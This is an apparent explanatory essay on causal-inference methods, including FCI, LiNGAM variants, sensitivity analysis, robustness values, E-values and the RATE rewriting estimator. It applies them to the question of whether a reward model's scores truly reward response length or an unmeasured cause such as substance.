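FCI, the algorithm that COAT mostly uses, does not assume causal sufficiency. It still assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct test results. It starts like PC, then runs an extra round of tests to remove edges that remain only because of hidden variables.

FCI puts a mark at each end of every remaining edge. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. A tail means that it does, perhaps indirectly. A circle means that FCI could not determine which. If nobody has filtered the responses, the edges read as follows:

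| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| length → score | Length causes the score. They may also share a hidden cause. |
| length ↔ score | Neither causes the other. They share a hidden cause. |
| length o→ score | The score does not cause length. Length may cause the score, they may share a hidden cause, or both. |
| length o–o score | Any of these relations is possible, in either direction. |

*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that FCI's current rules find every mark that independence tests can determine, if the tests make no errors. Tests on real data do make errors, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* warns that FCI's rules can spread an early mistake to other parts of the graph.

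### A padding instruction

An analyst tosses a coin for each prompt and, if it lands heads, adds an instruction to pad the answer. The instruction P affects only length. As before, hidden substance U affects length and score, and length has no effect on the score:

L = 0.5P + 0.8U + noise
R = 0.7U + noise

Every variable has a variance of 1. The instruction has a correlation of 0.50 with length and zero with the score. Among responses of equal length, however, its correlation with the score is −0.39, because the padded responses have less substance.

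PC makes the same mistake here as in the worked examples above. It draws an impossible arrow from the score to length or, if the analyst forbids that arrow, a false one from length to the score.

FCI also puts an arrowhead at length, but this means only that length does not cause the score. It leaves a circle at the score. Once the analyst specifies that the score has no effects, the circle becomes an arrowhead, giving length ↔ score. The graph now correctly shows that length does not cause the score and that something unmeasured affects both.

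This result does not depend on the coin toss. Any feature that is associated with length but not with the score would have the same effect, including the worked examples in the earlier case. The coin toss matters when length really does affect the score, because it guarantees that length did not influence the instruction. There are three possibilities:

| What links length and score | Instruction and score | Same, with length held fixed | FCI's edge |
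|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden substance | Uncorrelated | Correlated | length ↔ score |
| An effect of length | Correlated | Uncorrelated | length → score |
| Both | Correlated | Correlated | length o→ score |

FCI cannot resolve the last case, but the analyst can still calculate the effect of length on the score. The instruction can affect the score only through length, which makes it an instrumental variable. The instruction has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so if length raises the score by 0.30, the instruction has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 with the score. Dividing 0.15 by 0.5 recovers the effect of 0.30.

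The double-headed arrow depends on finding no correlation between instruction and score, so the analyst can miss a weak effect of length. With 1,000 responses, the analyst has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The instruction might also make the writing less clear. If the loss of clarity lowered the score by as much as the added length raised it, faithfulness would fail and FCI would wrongly rule out length as a cause of the score.

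In a table of ordinary response features, most columns will probably be correlated with each other and with the score, so FCI will return mostly circles. Dropping features that do not help predict the score can make this worse. If length and score are linked only because length affects the score, the instruction adds no information about the score once length is known and would be dropped, but FCI needs it to confirm that effect. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* gives a similar example and extends COAT to also look for variables outside the target's Markov blanket.

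### The residual check

A reward model always gives the same response the same score. If two responses to a prompt have identical features but different scores, the features must therefore omit or mismeasure something in the text that affects the score.

An analyst can check for missing causes by predicting the scores from the features with a flexible model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and measuring the unexplained variance on responses not used to fit the model. That variance can come from unextracted content, errors in the measured features, or a poor fit. More data or a different model should reduce the part due to poor fit. Annotating the features twice shows how much random error they contain, but not whether both annotations share a bias. Most of the variance left after accounting for poor fit and random error comes from unextracted content.

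A large residual therefore shows that the feature set is incomplete, but it doesn't show that a common cause is missing. Consider two reward models:

- One rewards length, with a coefficient of 0.56, and also rewards accuracy, which is unrelated to length.
- The other ignores length and rewards substance, which also makes responses longer, as in the example above.

In both cases, a regression on length gives a slope of 0.56 and leaves 69% of the variance unexplained. The slope is correct for the first reward model but entirely wrong for the second.

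Checking whether the residual is correlated with length cannot reveal a missing cause, because least squares always makes this correlation zero. For the second reward model, the true error term has a correlation of 0.56 with length, but the regression includes the correlated part of the error in its estimate of the slope. A small residual is more useful than a large one because it limits how much an omitted cause could matter.

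### Using non-Gaussian data

Some versions of LiNGAM allow for hidden causes. They check whether length and the residual are dependent in a way that a correlation would miss. They assume that effects are linear and that the variables, usually including the hidden ones, are non-Gaussian.

Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*, use a test that is easy to follow for two variables. Measure length and score from their averages, and suppose that R = βL + e, where e is independent of L. If length is skewed, there are three ways to calculate the same slope:

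β = E[LR] / E[L²] = E[L²R] / E[L³] = E[LR²] / E[L²R]

A hidden common cause makes the three calculations disagree. In the length-and-substance example without the padding instruction, suppose length is 0.8U + 0.6E, where E is everything else that affects length. If U and E are equally skewed, the calculations give 0.56, 0.62 and 0.88. The analyst can conclude that something is wrong with the simple model, but a curved relation between length and score could also cause the disagreement.

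Detecting a hidden cause does not always determine the effect. Return to the reward model that penalizes length, with R = −0.2L + 0.7U + noise. Schkoda and colleagues show that one can swap the roles of U and E without changing the distribution of the data. Here, that gives

R = 0.675L − 0.525E + noise

Both equations produce exactly the same lengths and scores, but length lowers the score in one equation and raises it in the other. No amount of data on these two variables would therefore determine even the sign of length's effect. If the analyst also measured another effect of substance that length does not influence, such as the number of correct facts, only one solution would remain.

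The available methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Condition or limit |
|---|---|
| lvLiNGAM | Finds the order and effects only among variables that hidden causes do not confound |
| ParceLiNGAM | Recovers the full structure only if no variable shares a hidden cause with one of its own causes, direct or indirect |
| BANG | Requires that no direct cause and effect share a hidden cause |
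| RCD | Works on any graph but cannot find the direction of an effect between two confounded variables |
| ReLVLiNGAM, by Schkoda and colleagues | Requires enough measured variables relative to hidden causes, and may return several possible effects |

A feature that affects the score and also shares a hidden cause with it violates the conditions of ParceLiNGAM and BANG. Length may well be such a feature.

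The ReLVLiNGAM paper compared the method with an older one, RICA, on six graphs, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. The causal paths that ReLVLiNGAM reported were more often real, but RICA found more of the real paths. The researchers gave RICA an advantage by telling it the true number of hidden variables. ReLVLiNGAM became less accurate as the graphs grew, because errors in early steps affected later ones. These results are encouraging for small graphs, but a reward model might have dozens of relevant features.

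### Comparing description lengths

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's method, CoCA, compares two explanations of the data, one in which the features cause the target and one in which a hidden factor causes both. It selects the explanation that can describe the data in fewer bits. This deals with the objection that one can always invent a hidden variable, because a hidden variable as complicated as length itself would take many bits to describe.

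CoCA assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise. In simulations with three hidden factors, it was accurate and confident with six or nine features, but had too little information with one or three. A summary measure of its accuracy stayed above 0.75 for every tested combination of features and hidden factors, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It also worked reasonably well when the data violated its assumptions about distributions, and its most confident answers were the most reliable.

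CoCA did less well on 47 pairs of real variables, of which the researchers had judged 41 to be mainly causal and 6 mainly confounded. It was biased toward calling pairs causal, an error that can lead to spurious attributions. Six confounded pairs are also too few to measure how often it would miss confounding.

Two of CoCA's assumptions fit reward models badly. First, its causal explanation treats the features as unrelated to each other. If worked examples lengthen responses, the correlation between examples and length would count as evidence for a hidden factor, even if both affect the score. Second, CoCA chooses between a causal explanation and a confounded one, but a real score may involve both. In an optical experiment where researchers could adjust the amount of confounding, CoCA was confident and correct near the extremes but very uncertain in the middle.

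### Comparing datasets

An analyst with responses from many sources, such as different language models or collections of prompts, can look for signs of a missing cause in how the sources differ. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) does this with pairs of observations from the same source, such as two responses, A and B. If length and score share no hidden cause, B's length doesn't help predict A's score once A's length is known. But if substance is a hidden cause and some sources have more of it than others, a long B suggests a source with substantial responses, which makes a high score for A more likely even when A's length is known.

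The test requires the processes that generate the variables to change independently from source to source, but they do not all have to change. The sources can share a reward model if they differ in how length comes about or in the distribution of the hidden cause. However, a newer language model might write longer answers and, for unrelated reasons, more accurate ones. These changes would not be independent, so the test could give a positive result even if there is no hidden cause within any source. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore advise reading a positive result as evidence of a hidden cause, dependent changes or both. A negative result is easier to interpret, provided there are enough sources to detect a hidden cause.

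In simulations and in data based on twin births in different US states, the test usually detected hidden causes that produced a large bias. It became weaker as the researchers controlled for more measured variables. The number of sources matters most, because each test uses only one pair of responses per source. Ten thousand responses from three language models would be much less useful than ten thousand from a hundred sources.

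A simpler test checks whether responses of the same length get the same average score in every source. This works badly when unmeasured causes of the score vary between sources. If one source has more accurate responses, its scores will be higher at every length, even if accuracy and length are unrelated. Karlsson and Krijthe simulated differences of this kind without any confounding. The simpler test raised more false alarms as the differences grew, while their test kept its false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

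StruBI, a method that Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth present in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), also tries to distinguish hidden causes from selection. It takes a causal graph of the measured variables and proceeds as follows:

1. For each variable, test which sources differ in its distribution given its measured direct causes.
2. Group variables whose distributions change between the same sources. Such joint changes suggest a hidden influence on the whole group.
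3. Check whether the group includes most of the variables that cause its members. If so, report selection, because a changed filter affects everything upstream of it. Otherwise, report a hidden common cause.

The researchers tested StruBI on measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells. When they hid one protein, StruBI reported a hidden common cause and found three of the four variables that the protein directly affected. When they kept only the samples with the highest levels of that protein before hiding it, StruBI reported selection and found six of its eight causes. On synthetic data, it was much more accurate than five other methods, including two versions of FCI.

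StruBI needs changes to be independent and rare enough that any one variable's process differs between fewer than half the pairs of sources. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) explains that if everything changes between all sources, the changes carry no information about what is connected. Switching to another language model probably changes length, tone and accuracy at once. Prompt instructions that each target one feature, like the padding instruction, would suit these methods better.

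### Random networks as a baseline

A graph may also contain arrows that the same analysis would find in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the large number of statistical tests. The paper reports that several methods of explaining neural networks give plausible results even for networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test explanations against such networks.

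To run the test, an analyst chooses a number that measures how strong a finding is, applies the same analysis to B randomised networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with an equal or stronger result) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach p = 0.048, and 100 can give p = 0.0099.

The paper applies this to probes, simple models that predict some property of a text from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that training produced the result. The layers that failed this comparison may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input words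 and survives random processing.

For a reward model, the analyst could randomise the weights, score the same responses and rebuild the graph. If 3 of 100 random networks gave length a coefficient at least as large as the trained model's, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. As a second baseline, the analyst could keep the pretrained language model and randomise only the final layer, which turns its output into a score. Comparing the two baselines could help distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of the preference data.

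Neither baseline would reveal a missing common cause. Length would have a false coefficient of 0.56 for a reward model trained to reward substance, and probably a much smaller one for random networks. The false attribution would easily pass the test because training produced the association between length and reward, even though it didn't make the model reward length.

A better baseline for this purpose is a scorer known to ignore length. For mathematics prompts, the analyst could write a program that gives one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, then run the whole analysis on its scores. If the graph has an arrow from length to those scores too, an arrow from length to the reward model's score is weak evidence that the reward model rewards length.

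## How strong must an omitted cause be to overturn an attribution?

An analyst who cannot rule out a missing common cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain away an arrow in the causal graph, then judge whether a cause that strong is likely to exist. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

### From smoking to Rosenbaum

Cinelli, Kumor and colleagues (2019) retell the best-known early case in *Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Structural Causal Models*. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a person's genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and the data alone could not refute this. Cornfield and colleagues (1959) asked how strong such a gene would have to be to explain the link. Smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. If smoking did not affect cancer risk, the gene would produce the largest difference between the groups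 when only carriers got cancer. Each group's risk would then be proportional to its share of carriers. The gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which experts considered implausible.

Paul Rosenbaum later developed a general method for treatments that are either present or absent. For a reward model, the treatment could be whether a response contains a list. Two responses with the same measured features may differ in their odds of containing a list because of something unmeasured. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ is the largest ratio allowed between those odds. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding (*A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, 2023). The analyst raises Γ until the effect could be zero.

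*Long Story Short* criticizes such a limit because it must hold for every case, and in some simple models no finite limit does, however weak the hidden cause is on average. These methods also usually require a binary treatment, which excludes length. For a closely related model, the paper converts odds into shares of variance. If a hidden cause can at most double or halve the odds of a list, it accounts for at most 11% of the variance in lists that the measured features don't explain.

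### The bias formula in shares of variance

The omitted-variable bias formula used earlier, γδ, requires guesses about two slopes in the units of a variable that nobody measured. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite it without those units. For length and score it becomes

|bias| = √(R²_score × R²_length / (1 − R²_length)) × (SD of remaining score / SD of remaining length)

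The two R² terms are partial R-squareds:

- R²_length is the share of the variance in length, after accounting for the other measured features, that the omitted cause explains.
- R²_score is the share of the variance in the score, after accounting for length and the other measured features, that the omitted cause explains.

The standard deviations (SD) refer to the same leftover variation.

In the length-and-substance example, the reward model ignores length, but length has a false coefficient of 0.22 even after the analyst controls for P, a rating that has a correlation of 0.9 with true substance. P leaves 48% of the variance in length unexplained, and P and length together leave 58% of the variance in the score. The omitted cause is the part of substance that P misses. It explains 25% of the remaining variance in length and 12% of the remaining variance in the score, so the bias is

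√(0.12 × 0.25 / 0.75) × √(0.58 / 0.48) = 0.20 × 1.10 = 0.22

This is the whole coefficient, as it should be.

Controlling for P raises the second factor from 0.83 to 1.10 because it leaves less variation in length, so an omitted cause with the same shares biases the attribution more. Measuring P is still worthwhile, because without it substance would explain 64% of the variance in length.

The formula also covers many omitted causes at once. Cinelli and Hazlett show that the bias from a group of omitted causes, even one that acts nonlinearly, is no larger than the formula gives for the group's combined shares. This matters for text because it has more unmeasured properties than anyone could list.

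### The robustness value

An analyst doesn't know the two shares. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore propose the robustness value (RV), the value at which two equal shares would reduce the estimate to zero. Let r be the partial correlation between length and score, and let f² = r² / (1 − r²). The bias equals the estimate when RV² / (1 − RV) = f², which gives

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here r is 0.197, f² is 0.041 and the robustness value is 18%. An omitted cause that explains less than 18% of both remaining variances cannot account for the whole coefficient. Anyone with a regression table can calculate the robustness value, because f is the coefficient's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. Cinelli and Hazlett's R package, sensemakr, calculates it automatically.

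The actual shares in the example are 25% and 12%, one above 18% and one below. An analyst who knew only that the omitted cause explained 12% of the score's remaining variance might wrongly dismiss it. The table gives other combinations that would also reduce the coefficient to zero.

| Share of remaining score variance | Share of remaining length variance needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 25% |
| 18% | 18% |
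| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 3.9% |

More data does not change these figures. The t-value for length is about 6.4 with 1,000 responses and would be about 200 with a million, but the robustness value is 18% in both cases. A stricter version of the robustness value measures how strong an omitted cause would have to be to make the coefficient statistically insignificant. At the 5% level, this stricter value is 13% with 1,000 responses and rises toward 18% as the sample grows.

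A high robustness value doesn't prove that an effect is real. Before the analyst measures P, the coefficient for length is 0.56 and has a robustness value of 49%, but it is just as false, because substance is a very strong omitted cause.

Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for this reason. Their example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages expressed more support for peace. The robustness value is only 13.9%, but they consider the direction of the effect fairly robust. Attackers knew little about individual villagers except their gender, and a confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variance in injuries. Even a confounder three times as strong as gender would leave about a third of the estimate. This argument depends on knowing how the violence was distributed,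 and an analyst of reward scores usually knows much less about why one response is longer than another.

### If omitted causes explain all the rest

The last row of the table is what Cinelli and Hazlett call an extreme scenario, in which an omitted cause explains all of the score's remaining variance. Such a cause would need to explain only 3.9% of the remaining variance in length to overturn the attribution. This figure is r², the squared partial correlation. Cinelli and Hazlett say that assuming 100% is often needlessly conservative, and suggest also trying 75% and 50%.

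The extreme scenario deserves more weight here. A reward model's scores contain no chance variation, so the omitted causes together explain 100% of the remaining variation in the scores. For this formula, omitted causes include measurement errors and curved relations. The analyst doesn't know how strongly their combined effect on the score correlates with length. After accounting for P, a correlation of 0.20 would be enough to reduce the coefficient to zero.

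In the example regression, the missing part of substance explains 25% of the remaining variance in length and 12% of the remaining variance in the score. All the omitted causes together explain 100% of the remaining variance in the score but only 3.9% of the remaining variance in length, because the other omitted causes are unrelated to length.

Most of what drives a real reward model's score may be unrelated to length, but that is a claim about the text and needs its own support. The analyst can't avoid providing that support by calling the unexplained variance noise. That defence is more plausible for human ratings, because the same person may judge the same response differently on another day.

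### Benchmarking against measured features

Judging in the abstract whether an unknown cause could explain 18% of anything is hard. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires such judgments. Analysts therefore often use measured features as benchmarks. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), for example, leaves out each measured variable in turn to see how strong a confounder it would have been.

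The result depends heavily on the benchmark. In the example, P explains 52% of the variance in length, and the part of substance that P misses explains only another 12%. An omitted cause that explains less than a quarter as much variance as P can therefore produce the whole coefficient. An analyst who used P as the benchmark would rightly conclude that the coefficient is fragile. But suppose the analyst had also measured politeness, which is almost unrelated to length, and used that as the benchmark instead. The coefficient would then look safe, because an omitted cause as strong as politeness would hardly change it. Cinelli and Hazlett warn about this and advise using only features that are plausibly among the strongest predictors as benchmarks.

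Even a strong benchmark can mislead if the analyst reads its strength directly from the regression. In a simulation by Cinelli and Hazlett, a treatment and an outcome are each the sum of a measured variable, an equally strong unmeasured variable and noise. The treatment has no effect, but the regression estimate is 0.5. Adjusting for an omitted cause as strong as the measured one should reduce this estimate to zero, but the informal benchmark, which takes the measured variable's strength directly from the regression, reduces it only to 0.31.

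Part of the problem is that the treatment is a collider. Holding it fixed makes the measured and omitted causes negatively associated, so the measured one looks weaker than it is. Its coefficient in the outcome regression is 0.5 when it should be 1. Cinelli and Hazlett derive bounds that correct for this and give the right answer, zero.

Earlier methods for bounding the effect of an omitted cause assume that it is unrelated to the measured features, or cover only the part of it that is unrelated. In text, measured and omitted variables are nearly always correlated, and according to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), these methods can then lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

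I doubt that benchmarks are much use for reward models, because analysts tend to measure what is easy to name. In the study of AI judges described earlier, a rubric's criteria explained only 10% of the variance in one judge's verdicts. Anyone who used those criteria as benchmarks would have badly underestimated what the rubric left out.

### E-values for preference rates

Analysts often summarise ratings as win rates. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed the E-value for comparing rates. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula, in which RR is the ratio of the two rates:

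E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose responses with a worked example win 60% of their comparisons and responses without one win 40%. The ratio is 1.5, and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. Accuracy could explain the whole difference if accurate responses were 2.37 times as likely to win as inaccurate ones, and 2.37 times as common among responses with worked examples as among those without. It could not if both ratios were smaller. As with the robustness value, one strong link can make up for a weaker one, so ratios of 4 and 1.8 would also be enough.

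Preference models such as Bradley-Terry give odds ratios. Here the odds of winning are 1.5 with a worked example and 0.67 without, a ratio of 2.25. Using that ratio directly would give an E-value of 3.93 and make the result look much more robust than it is. For outcomes that occur at least 15% of the time, the tutorial recommends first taking the square root of the odds ratio, which here gives 1.5, the same as the risk ratio. This correction always applies to preference data, since half of all compared responses win.

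The main weakness of the E-value is that it is calculated from the risk ratio alone, without information about which omitted causes exist. Every risk ratio of 1.5 therefore has an E-value of 2.37, whether or not the analyst overlooked an obvious cause. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), VanderWeele and Mathur acknowledge documented cases of misuse and call for reporting guidelines. They also note that of 69 comparison papers from the same journals that did not use E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

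Cinelli and Hazlett add that the E-value is only approximate for measures other than risk ratios, while the robustness value is exact for linear regression. The E-value therefore suits win rates and the robustness value suits scores.

### Hidden causes elsewhere in the graph

So far the omitted cause has affected both length and the score. A hidden cause of two features can also distort a feature's estimated effect on the score, and Cinelli and colleagues show how to calculate the size of this distortion in a linear model.

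Suppose worked examples make responses longer, and a hidden cause such as topic affects both the examples and the score. In the data, examples correlate at 0.5 with length and −0.2 with the score, and length correlates at 0.1 with the score. Holding examples fixed blocks the influence of topic and gives length an effect of 0.27.

But some of the correlation between examples and length might come from writers' habits. Examples would then be a collider between topic and habit, and holding them fixed would create a false association between length and score. The correct effect of length depends on how much of the 0.5 comes from habit:

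| Part of the 0.5 due to habit | Effect of length on score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.17 |
| All | 0.10 |

The estimate here could be almost three times too large, even though no hidden cause affects both length and the score. Checking only for common causes of a feature and the score would miss this error.

Cinelli and colleagues' algorithm derives such formulas from the graph and can also handle missing or reversed arrows. The analyst can often choose which unknown to vary, which helps if one is easier to judge than another. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) presents a more general method, which relaxes some of a model's assumptions and uses software to compute the range of effects that remain possible.

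### Machine-learning estimators

A reward model might reward length only up to a point, which a linear regression would miss. *Long Story Short* gives a version of the bias formula for flexible models such as random forests. It has an additional factor, ρ, which measures how closely the error that the omission causes on the length side is related to the error it causes on the score side. Suppose the least and the most substantial responses are both long, while the score rises steadily with substance. Substance could then strongly predict both length and score, but ρ, and therefore the bias, could still be zero. An analyst who knows nothing about ρ can set it to 1, the worst case.

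The paper's main example is the effect of eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, on financial assets. Eligible people had $19,559 more on average. Adjusting for income, age and other characteristics with random forests reduced the difference to about $9,000 in a partially linear model and $8,000 in a more flexible one. Allowing for sampling error at the 5% level, the robustness values were 5.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

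Those values are low, but the researchers had a specific omitted cause in mind. Employers often match part of their workers' contributions, up to 5% of salary. From this the researchers estimated that unmeasured employer characteristics might explain about 4% of the remaining variance in assets and 3% of the remaining variance in eligibility. With those values, the bias in the partially linear model would be at most $4,196, and the lower confidence limit would still be above zero, at $2,497. I know of no comparable basis for estimating how much substance a rating fails to capture.

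### Sensitivity analysis for text

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) reports Fong and Grimmer's condition for estimating the effect of a text's feature on its readers: any unmeasured content that affects readers' responses must be unrelated to the measured features. Ordinary writing rarely meets this condition. Fong and Grimmer (2023) instead ran randomised experiments on texts that a program generated from chosen attributes.

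Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, work with ordinary texts and bound the bias. They assume that all confounding is in the text, which is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random. It also suits reward scores if the analyst counts the prompt as part of the text. Their bound is

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² measures how badly the analyst's model predicts the outcome, and ν² becomes large when the rest of the text almost determines whether the feature is present. The C terms measure how much the omitted information would add to explaining the outcome and the feature. Lin and colleagues also define a robustness value as the absolute effect divided by σν. It is not a share of variance, so it can't be compared with the 18% above.

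The bound involves a tradeoff because a detailed representation of the rest of the text lowers σ by predicting the outcome better, but may also predict the feature so well that few comparable texts with and without the feature remain. For example, an analyst who controls for everything else in a response may find hardly any variation in length left.

The researchers first tested this on Amazon reviews. They calculated artificial counts of helpful votes from ten categories of words, so that they would know the true effects. They then treated one category as the feature and controlled for two to nine others. Controlling for more categories brought the estimates closer to the truth and raised the robustness values.

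A harder test used Reddit posts to compare how often people taking two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide and semaglutide, lost more than 5% of their body weight. A clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. The researchers tried many representations of the posts, and every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. Of the two representations with the highest robustness values, one scored posts on interpretable categories and gave the estimate closest to the trial's. The other used seven attributes extracted by GPT-3.5, and its estimate was positive but too small. Compressing the embeddings (numerical representations) from two language models to 200 dimensions moved their estimates into the trial's confidence interval.

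Lin and colleagues then set benchmarks for the first of these representations by removing categories such as exercise and healing, and separately by hiding drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. An omission as strong as any of these would still have left the estimate positive. However, the confidence interval included zero, so sampling error remained a problem.

*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) is closer to causal discovery. It bounds the correlation that can remain between two variables when a test controls for an embedding that has lost some information. The bound is also a product of two strengths but does not assume a linear model. In the length-and-substance example, P serves as the embedding. The part of substance that P does not capture explains 25% of the remaining variance in length and, before length is held fixed, 15%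 of the remaining variance in the score. The square root of their product is about 0.20, which is the entire partial correlation behind PC's false edge. An analyst could check each of PC's edges in this way.

### Use on reward models

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this kind for a reward model's scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied confounding in training data, which shows how much damage a known confounder can do but not how strong an unknown one would have to be to overturn an attribution. Researchers who study AI judges use informal checks. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures how much judges favour their own outputs, adds response length to its regression and finds the estimates virtually unchanged. This is good evidence that length is not the explanation, but it is not evidence against unmeasured causes.

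Other fields have also been slow to adopt formal methods. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at the 2017 issues of three leading political science journals and found 64 papers that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

An analyst who has regressed scores on features already has the numbers needed to calculate how strong an omitted cause must be to overturn an attribution. Judging how strong the omitted causes are is much harder, but an analyst who knows the correct result can work backwards from it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, did this for GPT-4.1's performance on altered competition mathematics problems. Standard adjustments predicted better performance than the model achieved, and the researchers calculated how strong the omitted variables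 had to be to account for the gap. The omitted variables had to be much stronger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. An analyst could do the same for a reward model with any feature whose true effect on the score is known, for example from an experiment.

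## Can edited responses settle what a reward model rewards?

The most direct way to learn a feature's true effect on the score is to change the feature and score the response again. Researchers could not make half of their subjects smoke, but anyone who can run a reward model can pad a response and compare the scores. Each new score takes little compute, and because the model always gives the same text the same score, any difference must come from the edit.

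Comparing a response with an edited version of it removes the problem of missing common causes. The two versions share a prompt, a topic and a writer, so none of these can explain a difference between their scores, and the analyst doesn't have to measure them or even know what they are. But the analyst still can't be certain which part of the edit changed the score.

### Why an edit is rarely clean

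Some edits come close to changing only one property. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a test on mathematics problems that replaces the final boxed answer and leaves the working alone. A reward model that rewards correctness should lower its score when a wrong answer replaces a right one, and raise it when a right answer replaces a wrong one. The paper's own reward model did both reliably. This edit may also change whether the answer matches the working above it. Testing both directions helps separate the two properties, because a model that rewarded only this match would tend to lower its score both times.

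Most properties are harder to isolate. Adding a worked example makes a response longer, and making it politer usually does too. Analysts therefore tend to ask a language model for a rewrite, but *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that language models have learned which concepts go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may shift others. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also acknowledges that a prompted rewrite may not isolate one aspect of the language. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* avoids this problem in its theoretical results by assuming that each rewrite changes a single causal attribute.

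Even trivial changes of wording can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Its answer changed 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone does not show gender bias.

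Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still find real effects, since it detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

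An analyst of a reward model could make the same comparison by checking whether an edit changes the score more than paraphrases do. Even if it does, the property the edit was meant to change may not be the reason. For example, a rewrite that makes a response politer might also fix its grammar, and the grammar could explain the larger change in score. Averaging over many responses removes random effects of wording but not a side effect that occurs in nearly every rewrite.

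### RATE

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with such side effects by rewriting each response twice. They start with responses that either have some attribute or lack it, and want to know how much the score would change on average if a response gained the attribute and nothing else changed. They compare three estimators:

- The naive estimator is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it.
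- The single-rewrite estimator has a language model reverse the attribute in each response. It subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and averages the differences.
- The double-rewrite estimator, RATE, has the language model reverse the attribute again. It compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original's score.

Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. If y originally has the attribute, the two rewriting estimators use these differences:

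single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If y originally lacks the attribute, RATE uses R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ArmoRM scored a short answer about solid-state drives at 0.134. It scored GPT-4o's longer version at 0.174, and GPT-4o's shortened rewrite of that version at 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with the single-rewrite estimator, but only 0.010 with RATE. About three-quarters of the gain remained after the shortening, probably because GPT-4o had tidied up a carelessly written answer.

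RATE can also separately average how much score responses lose when an attribute they originally had is removed, and how much responses that lacked it gain when it is added. Reber and colleagues found that these averages can differ substantially. For instance, adding a first worked example might raise the score a lot, while removing one of five might hardly lower it. The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

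### When the rewriting errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE's estimates are right on average and converge on the true effect as the number of responses grows.

One assumption is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been asked to change, so both rewrites are free of typos and the corrections cancel. But suppose that it adds correct content when it lengthens a response and removes content when it shortens one. RATE's bias is then

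average contribution of side effects after adding the attribute − average contribution after removing it

If the longer rewrites have 0.3 more units of substance than the shorter ones, and each unit adds 0.7 points, RATE overstates the effect of length by 0.21 points. This is omitted-variable bias again, except that here the rewriter created the link between length and substance.

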